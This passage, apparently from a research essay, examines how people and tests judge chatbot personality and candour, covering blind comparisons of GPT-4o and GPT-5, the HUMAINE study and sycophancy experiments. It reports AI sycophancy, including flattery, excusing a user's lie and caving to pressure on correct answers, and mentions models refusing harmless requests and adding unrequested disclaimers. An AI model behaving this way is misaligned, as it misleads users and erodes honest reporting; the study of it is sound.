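Language can change the scores too. *ChatGPT changes its personality in response to the language used*, a report from the Open University of Catalonia, describes a study in which ChatGPT displayed different personalities in different languages. Imperfect translation of the questions could explain some of this. But the scores also changed, in line with national stereotypes, when ChatGPT conversed with English speakers from different countries.

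Questionnaires written for humans may cover the wrong things when given to AI models. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) tested this with 300 new items about habits such as giving unrequested disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. Their answers were consistent and fell into five groups, which Contreras named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

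The models also wrote 2,500 replies to ordinary prompts, and 151 people rated a sample of 300 for the same five qualities. The models' descriptions of themselves barely matched these ratings, with an average correlation of 0.09 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

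Unreliable human ratings can't fully explain the mismatch, because those ratings agreed much better with automated judges' ratings (0.51). The results for single traits are uncertain because there were only 25 models. Agreement was highest for verbosity (0.40), but even for that trait, the models' answers hardly predicted how many words they wrote.

A model's answers can also depend on the type of question. Contreras asked models to choose a response to described situations and to rate statements about the same habits, and the models ranked quite differently on the two tasks. A user who asks a chatbot whether it is honest or warm therefore learns little about how it behaves, even if it gives the same answer every time.

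### How many prompts a comparison needs

A better test is to give two models the same ordinary prompts and have people rate the replies. Suppose each model answers P prompts, R times each, and the researcher averages the difference between their ratings. The variance of this average, which measures how much it would change in a new test of the same kind, is

V(prompt)/P + V(sampling)/(PR)

V(prompt) is the variance of the true difference across prompts. One model might be much warmer than the other about bereavement but no warmer about tax. V(sampling) is the variance that random sampling adds when each model gives one reply. The formula follows from one for a single model's score in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), and leaves out differences between raters, which a full statistical model has to include.

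Resampling, or sending the same prompt to the same model again, increases R and so reduces only the second term, while reducing the first term requires more prompts. If the true difference varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 1 point, V(prompt) is 1. With five prompts, the standard error (the square root of the variance above) is then at least √(1/5), or 0.45 points, however often the researcher resamples them. With 50 prompts, it is at least 0.14 points.

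The table also assumes that V(sampling) is 1.

| Prompts | One reply each | Ten replies each | Unlimited replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Sending 50 prompts once each gives a standard error of 0.20, while sending five prompts ten times each gives 0.47, though both tests take 50 replies from each model. If one model is really half a point warmer on average, the first test would probably detect it, but the second could easily miss it or make the other model look warmer.

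Setting the two variances equal is fairly realistic for overall liking, since Fradkin and colleagues found that they were almost the same size. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that when two models answer the same questions in a test of ability, sampling usually adds more uncertainty than the choice of questions. Resampling therefore helps more in those tests, but it can't make up for having too few questions.

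The prompts also have to differ enough from one another. A researcher learns little about how a model handles bad medical news from ten rewordings of a request for feedback on a poem. Treating related questions as independent also makes the result look more precise than it is. Miller found that, on a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was about three times the naive one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* deals with this by keeping all the rewordings of a question together when estimating the uncertainty.

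Miller advises against removing the random variation by setting the software to always pick the most likely text, because this changes the behaviour under study. If a model flatters in 40 per cent of its replies to a prompt, this setting might make it flatter every time or never, and neither would match what users see.

Variation between prompts hardly matters to people who only care about one task. Someone who uses a chatbot only to edit a weekly newsletter could give two models the same few issues, sample many responses to each, and learn which model is blunter about that newsletter, though they would still have little idea which is blunter about anything else.

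## What people can tell apart when the names are hidden

Someone who sends two models enough prompts and rates the replies can find out which model is blunter, but other readers may not notice the difference. If people can't tell two models apart without the names, their opinions about the models' characters must come largely from something other than the replies.

### Telling apart and preferring

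A discrimination test measures whether people can tell two things apart, regardless of which they prefer. A preference test can't replace it. Suppose model A praises its users, model B doesn't, and every reader notices. If half the readers like praise and the other half dislike it, the vote will split 50–50, just as it would if everyone chose at random.

An uneven vote is more informative than an even one. If the names are hidden and each model comes first equally often, a clear majority for model A means that at least some readers noticed a difference between the replies. The vote doesn't show what that difference was. It might have been warmth or just a shorter reply.

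The usual discrimination test in food research is the triangle test. A taster gets three samples, two of one product and one of another, and has to pick the odd one out. Someone who can't taste any difference will still be right a third of the time. If a share s of the tasters really can tell the products apart and the rest guess, the proportion of correct answers is

p = s + (1 − s)/3

and solving for s gives

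s = (p − 1/3) / (2/3)

Suppose 52 of 120 tasters (43 per cent) pick the odd sample. Guessing alone would produce at least that many correct answers only one or two times in a hundred, so some of the tasters could almost certainly taste a difference. But s, the estimated share who could, is only 0.15, or about 18 people. The other 34 who answered correctly probably guessed.

A triangle test is harder to set up with chatbots than with beer, because replies from the same model vary more than bottles of the same beer. If the researcher showed one reply twice, anyone could find the odd one out by matching the text. The two replies from the same model therefore have to be separate samples, and the reader has to judge which two of the three are most alike. Even then, a reader may pick the wrong reply because it happens to recommend something different from the other two. The test therefore compares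 the difference between the models with the variation in each model's own replies.

### A measure of sensitivity

The share of "true discriminators" is convenient but crude, since few people can always or never tell two products apart. Psychologists more often use a measure called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). Imagine that each reply gives the reader an impression of warmth, and that these impressions vary from reply to reply around an average for each model. Then

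d′ = (average for B − average for A) / standard deviation of the impressions

With a d′ of 0, the models feel equally warm on average. With a d′ of 1, their averages are one standard deviation apart, but even if B is warmer on average, a reader will still often find a reply from A warmer than one from B.

The measure d′ allows comparisons between different kinds of test. The figures below come from the standard calculation, which assumes that impressions have a bell-shaped distribution.

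| d′ | Correct when asked which of two replies is warmer (chance: 50%) | Correct in a triangle test (chance: 33%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 36% |
| 1 | 76% | 42% |
| 2 | 92% | 60% |

When two models differ in warmth by a d′ of 1, readers do well if they know to look for warmth and poorly in a triangle test. For the same models and readers, results corrected for guessing would suggest that 52 per cent can tell the models apart when asked directly about warmth, but only 13 per cent in the triangle test. The triangle test is harder because readers have to compare three replies without knowing what to look for, and two replies from one model can easily differ more than replies from different models. Readers who do poorly in a triangle test may therefore still notice the difference if someone points it out.

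### Three lagers and one wine

Beer drinkers often have firm opinions about brands they can hardly tell apart by taste. Gevirtz, in *For Euro pale lagers difference is in label, not taste*, reports on blind tastings of Heineken, Stella Artois and Czechvar (sold in Europe as Budvar). The economists Johan Almenberg and Anna Dreber and the writer Robin Goldstein analysed the results and concluded that consumers were "largely unable to distinguish between different brands of European lagers".

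Goldstein put the finding more strongly in Blind Taste's *hide the label hide the difference* (2014), writing that people can't distinguish the three brands in blind tastings. The paper's "largely" is safer, because a test could easily miss a small group of tasters who can. A triangle test with 120 tasters, for example, has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an ability to tell the products apart only if about one taster in six has it.

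People also report preferences when there is no difference to detect. Researchers can test for this with a placebo pair, which is two samples from the same source presented as if they might differ. The wine tasting by Mantonakis and colleagues also works as a placebo test, because people named a favourite although all their glasses held the same wine.

A finding that 90 per cent of readers prefer one of two chatbots doesn't show that 90 per cent could tell them apart, because some would also have named a favourite between two replies from the same model. One of those replies may really be warmer, but it would be a mistake to attribute the warmth to a difference between models.

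People can also miss a real difference, as half the students in Bo and colleagues' experiment apparently did when one of their two chatbots was sycophantic.

### What software can tell apart

Software can tell some chatbots apart by their replies. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, on replies from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. It named the right chatbot for 97.1 per cent of new replies, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

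The researchers also tried the task themselves with only two models, and got 60 to 70 per cent right, against 50 for guessing. If they judged one text at a time and had no bias towards either name, this corresponds to a d′ of between 0.5 and 1. They could tell the models apart to some extent, but often misjudged single replies.

These were a few language model researchers, so their score is a poor estimate of how well ordinary users could do. Most users have had less practice at spotting the habits of several models, but someone who has talked to one chatbot every day for a year may know its manner better than a researcher does.

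The classifier's success shows that the models wrote differently, at least in early 2025, but it is much weaker evidence about their personalities. A program can detect that one model uses certain words or openings slightly more often, and combine many such clues that no reader would consciously notice. Sun, Yin and colleagues found that much of the identifying information was in the choice of words. But they could still identify the source after another model had rewritten, translated or summarised the texts, so some of the differences were probably in the content. Neither result shows that one model was warmer or more honest than another.

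### GPT-4o and GPT-5

The best-known dispute about a chatbot's personality led to two blind comparisons within weeks. Within hours of GPT-5's release on 7 August 2025, users complained that the new model was colder, less creative and more "robotic" than GPT-4o, according to the technology news site VentureBeat. But one Reddit user quoted by the site, who felt they had lost their only friend, was complaining about the loss of GPT-4.5, which neither blind comparison included.

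An anonymous developer soon put up a website where people could test their own preference. Visitors chose 5, 10 or 20 rounds. In each round they saw two replies to the same prompt, one from GPT-4o and one from GPT-5 without its extended reasoning, and voted for the better one. At the end, the site revealed which model they had chosen more often. VentureBeat reported that a slight majority of the people who posted their results on social media preferred GPT-5.

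That majority means little, because it includes only people who found the site, finished the test and chose to publish their result. A GPT-4o loyalist who turns out to prefer GPT-5 might think that worth posting, or might keep quiet about it. VentureBeat also reported that many technical users favoured GPT-5, while people who used chatbots for emotional support or creative work often favoured GPT-4o. This is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from the same posts.

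Individual results from the shorter tests are also unreliable. Someone who chose at random would favour one of the models by at least 4–1 in 38 per cent of five-round tests, but by at least 16–4, the same ratio, in only about 1.2 per cent of 20-round tests.

The developer had told both models to give short, unformatted replies, because otherwise it was too easy to tell which was which. This was a sensible way to keep the test blind, and the need for it is informal evidence that people could recognise the models by their usual style. But it also removed much of what people were arguing about, since GPT-4o's admirers liked its expansive replies. VentureBeat described the standardised replies as the core experience of most users, but ChatGPT users normally saw the models without that instruction.

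### A double-blind test of the same models

Surge AI, a company that supplies AI developers with human evaluations and training data, ran a more careful test. It paid 490 vetted raters to hold 850 conversations. The raters wrote their own prompts on subjects likely to bring out personality, such as venting about a bad day or asking for sensitive advice. Surge sent each prompt through the API to the chat versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5. The raters saw the replies labelled "Model A" and "Model B", with the labels reshuffled for every conversation.

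The raters then answered 13 questions about each model's tone, emotional intelligence, sycophancy and other traits, and explained their answers. They also said which reply was better overall. They preferred GPT-4o in 48 per cent of the conversations and GPT-5 in 43 per cent, and 9 per cent were ties.

Surge AI described this as a slight preference near the start of its article and as a "clear preference" in the conclusion. It gave no margin of error, but a rough one is easy to calculate. The percentages correspond to about 408 conversations for GPT-4o and 366 for GPT-5. Leaving out the ties, and treating the conversations as independent,

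z = (408 − 366) / √(408 + 366) ≈ 1.5

GPT-4o won 52.7 per cent of the conversations that had a winner, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 49 to 56 per cent. If people had no overall preference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 13 per cent of the time (p ≈ 0.13). The result is therefore compatible with both a modest preference for GPT-4o and no preference. The company would have needed about 2,900 conversations to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gap of this size.

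The conversations weren't fully independent either, since 490 people held 850 of them. Someone who likes effusive replies will tend to vote for them each time. If two votes from the same person had a correlation of 0.3, z would fall to about 1.4.

It is also unclear how many preferences were ties. The body of the article describes a seven-point scale with "About the same" in the middle, but its appendix lists eight answers, including two for people who were unsure or saw a negligible advantage for one model. The number of ties depends on how the company counted those two answers.

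The results for sycophancy are much clearer. Raters flagged at least a minor problem with sycophancy 9 per cent of the time for GPT-4o and 2 per cent for GPT-5, or about 77 and 17 times in 850 conversations. Even in the least favourable case, where raters never flagged both models in the same conversation, z is about 6. Repeated conversations with the same people can't explain a gap that large, and neither can the models' names, which the raters didn't see. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI also measured a fall in sycophantic replies, from 14.5 per cent to less than 6 per cent.

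These flags record what raters thought was sycophantic, so they aren't a count of false statements or undeserved praise. They were also rare. If the rates hold for other conversations of this kind, a user would have a 39 per cent chance of noticing no sycophancy in ten conversations with GPT-4o, and an 82 per cent chance with GPT-5. Two people who had each used GPT-4o for a week could easily disagree about whether it was sycophantic.

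Blind raters also supported part of the complaint about coldness. They marked more than half of each model's replies as sounding robotic, but clearly fewer of GPT-4o's. Some raters praised GPT-4o's casual phrasing and emoji, and some found GPT-5 too detached for an emotional conversation. One advantage of GPT-5 was that it more often ended with an offer to continue. Some raters found GPT-4o's lack of follow-up dismissive, though others found GPT-5's offers formulaic.

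Raters could vote for or against a model because of the same quality. One felt that GPT-4o had sensed their vulnerability and replied like a friend. Another, who wanted practical advice, found its reply unnecessarily emotional. A nearly even vote is to be expected when people notice a difference but disagree about whether they like it. The protesters of August 2025 therefore have better evidence that the new model's manner had changed than that most people would like it less.

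Surge AI paid for the test itself and says that no AI developer took part. But it sells human evaluation, so it benefits when human raters find differences that automatic tests miss. This doesn't justify dismissing its figures, but it is a reason to trust them more than the adjectives. The test used the API, without the memory and settings that many angry users had built up in the ChatGPT app.

### Which qualities produce a verdict

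*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a far larger blind study with more models and a wider range of people. It is a project of Prolific, a company that recruits paid participants for research. The 23,404 participants, recruited in the United States and Britain by age, ethnicity and politics, compared 28 models, two at a time.

Each participant chose a topic and typed messages that went to two models at once, shown side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". After at least three messages, participants could compare the models on four qualities and choose an overall winner, with a tie allowed each time. The median conversation had six turns, and the whole task took about 15 minutes.

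The share of ties depended heavily on the question.

| What participants compared | Ties |
|---|---|
| Overall winner | 10% |
| Communication style, including tone and personality | 17–20%, depending on age group |
| Performance on the task, including reasoning | 32% among people aged 18–34, rising to 39% among those aged 55 and over |
| Trust, ethics and safety | 65% |

People nearly always picked a winner and usually said whose manner they preferred, but on trust, ethics and safety they gave no verdict in about two comparisons in three. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may have become similar in this respect, or that open-ended conversations give people too little evidence to judge. An automated analysis classified 71.5 per cent of the conversations as requests for information and 10.5 per cent as requests for personal advice. A chat about football or recipes may not have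 required either model to disappoint the user or admit a mistake.

The question's wording may have contributed too. It combined reliability, transparency, ethical conduct and safety, so a participant who found one model more open and the other more careful could reasonably have called it a tie. This also makes the question only a loose measure of candour.

A low tie rate doesn't prove that people can tell models apart, as the wine drinkers demonstrated. Nor does a high one prove that they can't. The statistical model used in HUMAINE treats the size of a difference and the readiness to choose separately. If A's advantage over B is η, the chances that A wins, that the two tie and that B wins are in the proportions

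e^η : ν : e^−η

where ν is larger for questions on which people more readily call a tie. When two models are evenly matched, a ν of 0.22 gives 10 per cent ties and a ν of 3.7 gives 65 per cent. Now suppose that A has enough of an advantage to win twice as often as B. With the smaller ν, A wins about 60 per cent of comparisons and B 30. With the larger one, A wins about 24 per cent and B 12. The underlying advantage is the same in both cases, but most people have declined to choose.

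Ties make a ranking less precise. If 90 per cent of overall comparisons have a winner but 35 per cent of comparisons on trust do, a researcher needs about 2.6 times as many comparisons on trust to get the same number with a winner.

HUMAINE's rankings are better evidence than its tie rates that people can tell models apart without names. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with an estimated 95.6 per cent probability of being the best-liked model. If nobody could tell the models apart, no model should have stood out so clearly across so many comparisons. Many models lower in the ranking had overlapping margins of error.

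Participants also judged manner separately from competence, at least in part. Grok 3 ranked second on task performance but eighth on communication style. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked second on how smoothly it handled the conversation but twelfth on trust, ethics and safety. If people had given their favourite top marks for everything, the rankings would have matched more closely. The paper is inconsistent about which model ranked first on communication style. Gemini is first on every question in the results section, but a DeepSeek model is first on communication style in the discussion.

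Which models people liked depended heavily on their age. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium came first among Americans under 35 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. So an even vote overall can hide quite strong and opposite preferences within the population.

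Participants couldn't see the models' names, but they watched the replies appear in real time and could see which model was faster, so some of their preferences may have been for speed. The study also provides little evidence about impressions that take weeks to form, since even its long conversations lasted only minutes.

### When nobody sees a second model

Most users talk to one chatbot and form an opinion of it without seeing two replies side by side. Differences between models may be much harder to detect in these opinions than in direct comparisons.

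Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, randomly assigned 150 Americans to talk to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash, 50 to each. Another 50 read a fixed text written by AI. The main aim was to see whether talking about someone else's dilemma with a chatbot changed people's priorities, but participants also rated the assistant afterwards. Everyone saw the heading "AI assistant" with "Thinking partner" below it, and the model names stayed hidden even in the explanation at the end.

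Participants gave ratings on seven measures, including likeability, the quality of the replies, and moral trust. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Rahman and colleagues found no significant difference between the models on any of them. The largest gap was 0.70 points, on a seven-point question about whether the assistant had behaved rightly or wrongly.

This is weak evidence that the models seemed alike. The smallest gap the study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting was 0.73 points, barely more than the largest gap it observed. The effect of the AI label in Festor and colleagues' second experiment was equivalent to about 0.47 points on a seven-point scale. Rahman and colleagues could easily have missed a difference of that size between two models, and they say themselves that they can't rule out modest differences.

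The small groups are part of the problem. Halving the smallest detectable gap would have taken about 200 people per model. Having different people rate each model also adds noise, because one person's 5 may be another's 6. A side-by-side comparison would remove that noise.

The models clearly differed in at least one way, the length of their first replies. Everyone opened with the same message, and the median reply was 191 words from Claude, 151 from ChatGPT and 87 from Gemini. The ratings showed no clear effect of this difference. They also showed no significant difference between talking to an assistant and reading the fixed text, so they probably aren't sensitive enough to detect a subtle difference in character.

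The instructions may also have made the models more alike than usual. All three had to act as a thinking partner without recommending anything or settling the dilemma, so a model that would normally tell the user what to do could not. The study therefore doesn't rule out clear differences in how the same models ordinarily behave. It does suggest that a user who has spent ten minutes with one unnamed chatbot can't say much about how it compares with the others.

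### Scoring personality without readers

Automated scoring avoids much of the noise in human ratings and can cover far more replies. In October 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis introduced AA-PersonalityBench, a standard test for comparing models' personalities. According to the company's *AI Model Evaluations*, it scores how models communicate "rather than whether they are correct". It covers 30 judged personality traits, which the company combines into eight indexes, and 21 measured characteristics of communication.

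The judged traits need more justification than the measured ones. A computer can count words or exclamation marks without a theory of what they mean to a reader, but a score for a trait like warmth depends on who or what does the judging. The description includes neither the judge's identity nor any comparison with human impressions. The prompts are private, which makes it harder for developers to train their models for the test but also prevents outsiders from checking whether the prompts resemble what people ask.

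Other researchers have published such a check for their own benchmark. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, used a language model to judge whether ten models' behaviour in simulated conversations was good or bad for users. When human experts reviewed some of the cases, their majority verdict matched the automated one 83.3 per cent of the time. Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.667. The correction works like the one in the triangle test. Here chance agreement was about 50 per cent, so

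κ = (0.833 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.67

That is reasonable agreement, though about one in six verdicts differed. It also concerns experts applying written criteria, and ordinary users might not notice the same behaviour or describe it the same way. In Contreras's study, human raters and automated judges agreed only moderately.

A personality score can therefore be perfectly repeatable and still a poor guide to how a model comes across. To test this, Artificial Analysis could show people unnamed replies from two models with different warmth scores and ask which model seems warmer. If readers agreed with the benchmark 76 per cent of the time, the difference would correspond to a d′ of about 1. If they agreed only half the time, the benchmark might still measure something real about the models, but it would not be what users mean by warmth.

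## Why candour is harder to judge than warmth or tone

If most readers find a reply warm, that is good evidence that it is, because warmth is largely the wording's effect on readers. If most readers find a reply candid, that is much weaker evidence that it is. Anyone can judge the warmth of "I'm so sorry, that sounds exhausting" from the words alone. To judge whether "Your contract doesn't let the landlord do that" is candid, a reader would need to know what the contract says and whether the reply left out any doubts. People often ask a chatbot because they don't know such things.

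Hiding the models' names removes the label effect, but raters still don't know what is in the contract. This may be one reason participants in HUMAINE, Prolific's large blind study, declared many more ties on trust, ethics and safety than on communication style. Raters who have to give a verdict anyway will probably rely on what they can see, such as how confident or critical a reply sounds.

### Trust before and after the truth comes out

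Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, measured how much people can tell from an answer alone. They showed 5,151 American chatbot users a screenshot of one question and its answer for at least 30 seconds. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug. Some people saw a correct answer and others a badly wrong one. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg.

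Participants rated how much they would trust the chatbot, learned whether its answer was correct, and then rated it again. Before they knew, they trusted the chatbot only slightly more when its answer was correct than when it was wrong (d = 0.084). Afterwards the difference was very large (d = 1.935). If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of a correct answer would trust the chatbot more than a randomly chosen reader of a wrong one 52 per cent of the time in the first rating and 91 per cent in the second.

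The second figure is unsurprising because the researchers had just told people whether the chatbot was right. The first is more informative. People did slightly better when asked directly about accuracy, but they still rated correct answers an average of 3.78 on a five-point scale and wrong ones 3.63.

Many of the screenshots also included a sign of high or low confidence, which the researchers attached to correct and wrong answers alike. People who saw one rated high-confidence answers 3.77 for accuracy on average and low-confidence answers 3.62. Their average ratings for correct and wrong answers were also 3.77 and 3.62, so the sign of confidence affected ratings about as much as correctness did.

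These people were judging answers to someone else's question, and a gardener with a dying snake plant might have been quicker to doubt the advice. A wrong answer can also be candid, since the model's evidence may have pointed to it. But readers who can't spot a fivefold error in a dose are unlikely to notice when a model leaves out its doubts about the dose. They may also not realise that they miss such things. In a separate survey of 1,000 American chatbot users, Warren and colleagues found that 95 per cent were at least somewhat confident that they could evaluate the accuracy of chatbots' answers.

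### When agreement seems objective

Personal advice is harder to judge than a drug dose, because there may be no agreed answer and the user usually prefers one answer already. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified. In another experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single reply. In both experiments, people who got the sycophantic replies trusted the AI more and rated the quality of its replies 9 per cent higher.

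The researchers also used a language model to search participants' written comments for remarks that the AI was objective, fair or unbiased. Such remarks appeared in 7 per cent of comments about the sycophantic AI and 8 per cent of comments about the other AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). Cheng and colleagues call this a limited exploratory analysis, because participants may have thought the AI was objective without saying so.

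Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), an article about the later journal version, reports that participants judged both kinds of AI objective equally often. It takes this as a sign that users couldn't tell when an AI was being overly agreeable. But neither version in the live experiment was impartial, since one had instructions to side with the user and the other to side against them. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would recognise an impartial adviser. It does show that some people will call an AI objective even when its instructions decided in advance whose side it would take.

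Sycophantic replies can also sound impartial. According to Stanford University, the models in the study rarely told users outright that they were right, and tended to use neutral, academic language. One user had pretended to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed, and asked whether this was wrong. A model excused the lie without gushing praise, replying that the user's actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

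People are quicker to see bias in a chatbot that disagrees with them. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people, who saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. The disagreeable chatbots may have been biased, since they challenged people's beliefs, but the sycophantic ones also presented the facts one-sidedly, which made people's views more extreme and more certain. Similarly, one student in Bo and colleagues' programming experiment rated a chatbot as unreliable because it had contradicted the student's mistaken theory.

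*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the Stanford study, added an experiment with 801 people that measured how objective they thought the adviser was. The more objective it seemed, the more a sycophantic reply convinced them they were right. The cause could run either way, because people who already felt vindicated may have called the adviser objective for that reason. Warning users may not help much, since the labels that Ibrahim and colleagues tested lowered trust without reliably changing the chatbot's influence.

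People may judge chatbots better when they can compare them. In one experiment in Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people discussed a personal situation with three unnamed chatbots. One agreed with them, one stayed neutral and one challenged them, but all three had the same instructions on tone and style. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6 per cent picked the one that agreed, often because they felt it understood them best. People who picked the one that challenged them were more likely to say their choice had given the most objective advice.

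Those people had evidently noticed a difference in how the chatbots treated their views. It is less clear whether they had recognised candour, because the challenging chatbot was instructed to point out flaws and contradictions in everyone's reasoning. People who equate criticism with objectivity will overrate such a chatbot, and those who look for agreement instead will make the same mistake with a flattering one.

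### Saying the same thing in a friendlier way

To find out whether people trust a reply for its content or its tone, researchers have to vary the two separately. Cheng and colleagues did this in their experiment with imagined conflicts. Some replies sided with the reader and others said the reader was in the wrong. Each came in two versions, one neutral and machine-like and the other sounding like a close friend.

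The friendly wording did not significantly change how right people thought they were, but it did affect their moral trust in the AI. Moral trust was a score from 0 to 7 that combined six qualities, including truthfulness, integrity and considerateness. The table shows differences from the neutral reply that said the reader was wrong, as implied by the published regression figures.

| Content of the reply | Neutral wording | Friendly wording |
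|---|---|---|
| Says the reader is in the wrong | 0 | +0.41 |
| Sides with the reader | +0.61 | +0.39 |

People had clearly more moral trust in the AI that took their side when the wording was neutral, but this advantage disappeared when the wording was friendly. The estimates are imprecise, and the difference between the two styles was barely statistically significant, so the advantage may only have shrunk. Still, the result suggests that people can accept an unwelcome verdict from an AI quite well if it sounds kind.

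It also shows a problem with asking raters how truthful or honest a model is. The friendly and neutral versions of a critical reply made the same argument, but raters scored the friendly one higher on a measure that included truthfulness. A researcher who used this score to compare two models' candour could easily rate the friendlier model as more candid.

### Accuracy and approval in the Duke study

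Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared how a model behaved in automated tests with how people rated it in conversation. The two Duke University researchers created four personas from one model, GPT-5.4-mini, by changing its system prompt:

- The objective persona had instructions to put accuracy first, correct mistakes directly and change its position only for a good reason.
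- The soft-sycophantic persona had instructions to start by agreeing and to raise any concerns gently.
- The hard-sycophantic persona had instructions to agree even when it had doubts, and never to say that the user was wrong.
- The baseline persona had no added instructions.

The table shows their results on four automated tests, in per cent.

| Test | Objective | Baseline | Soft-sycophantic | Hard-sycophantic |
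|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to neutral questions | 53.0 | 54.3 | 53.6 | 53.6 |
| Correct answers after repeated pressure | 81.9 | 59.6 | 44.7 | 8.7 |
| Took the writer's side in both versions of a dispute | 19.4 | 24.6 | 40.7 | 62.7 |
| Gave more positive feedback when the user liked the work | 65.2 | 94.7 | 91.6 | 90.4 |

The neutral questions came from MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning. All four personas did about equally well on it, so the instructions had hardly affected what the model could answer. The pressure test used questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. After the model's first answer, a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong or alternative answer. The hard-sycophantic persona ended up with the right answer less than one time in ten, although it used the same model as the objective persona.

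For the first of two experiments with people, Naveed and Fain recruited 200 Americans and randomly assigned each to one persona. Participants discussed three proposals with it: stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. A typical discussion lasted three or four exchanges. After each discussion, participants rated the AI from 1 to 5 on several questions, including whether they trusted its information and reasoning.

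The objective persona averaged 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.26 for the baseline. After adjusting for topic and people's initial views, the gap was 0.52 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.25 to 0.78). The objective persona also scored lower than the other three on respect and satisfaction. It averaged 3.66 for respect, while the hard-sycophantic persona averaged 4.47.

Participants therefore placed less trust in the persona that held on to the most correct answers than in one that gave up many more of them. But they didn't knowingly choose the less accurate AI, because they never saw the automated tests and the proposals they discussed had no correct answer that could have exposed a mistake. Naveed and Fain say they can't tell whether people would prefer less accurate replies, because they measured accuracy and approval in different tasks.

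It is also unclear how much of the gap came from tone. The objective persona was told to be respectful, but also to be brief and skip unnecessary praise, while the sycophantic personas were told to be warm. People may have disliked the disagreement, the brisk tone or both. The experiment with friendly and neutral wording suggests that tone could account for a good part of the gap.

Participants became less confident in their opinion in 13.9 per cent of discussions with the objective persona, compared with 3.6 per cent with the baseline. This could be a benefit of candour if they had been overconfident, but nobody can say whether they were on topics like these.

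In the second experiment, 198 other people wrote two emails, one about a wrong delivery and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them after feedback from one of the personas. The emails improved by similar amounts in all four groups, from 0.24 to 0.34 points on a five-point scale, as scored by an automated grader that had no information about the persona. The emails may have been too easy, since 64 per cent of the participants described their English as advanced. If more candid feedback doesn't lead to a noticeably better email, users have little reason to value it.

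The automated tests also suggest that candour isn't a single quality. The baseline was much better than the hard-sycophantic persona at resisting pressure, but it was slightly more likely to give warmer feedback when users said they liked the work. So someone who checks facts with a model and someone who shows it their poems could reasonably disagree about how candid it is.

### What OpenAI's testers noticed

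Experienced testers sometimes sense a problem that measurements miss. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this happening with the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made ChatGPT more flattering and more likely to encourage anger and impulsive actions. Before the release, the company's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it.

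Some of OpenAI's expert testers, however, said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the other results were positive, but began withdrawing it within days. It later said that the release was the wrong decision and that it should have paid more attention to the testers.

The testers were right that something was wrong, but they hadn't clearly identified the problem. OpenAI says that they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The testers designed models professionally and had previously discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o. If they noticed the change in tone more readily than the loss of candour, we can hardly expect ordinary users to do better.

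The favourable measurements were largely compatible with the model being sycophantic, because none of the tests that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The A/B test recorded measures such as thumbs-up ratings and how much people used the model, and a flattering model can do well on both. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, and believes this probably made it more agreeable, so asking whether users liked the model was a poor way to detect the problem.

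This is one case, well known because the update failed. Interconnects AI points out that odd models are common during development and that finding what is wrong with them can be very hard. OpenAI hasn't said how often its testers had a similar feeling about updates that turned out fine.

That missing figure matters. Suppose that one update in ten has a serious fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 80 per cent of the faulty updates and 30 per cent of the sound ones. Out of 100 updates, they would feel uneasy about eight faulty ones and 27 sound ones. Only 23 per cent of the updates that made them uneasy would be faulty, but that is still more than double the rate among all updates. A company would have good reason to delay a release and look for the cause, but not to conclude that the model had begun to flatter users.

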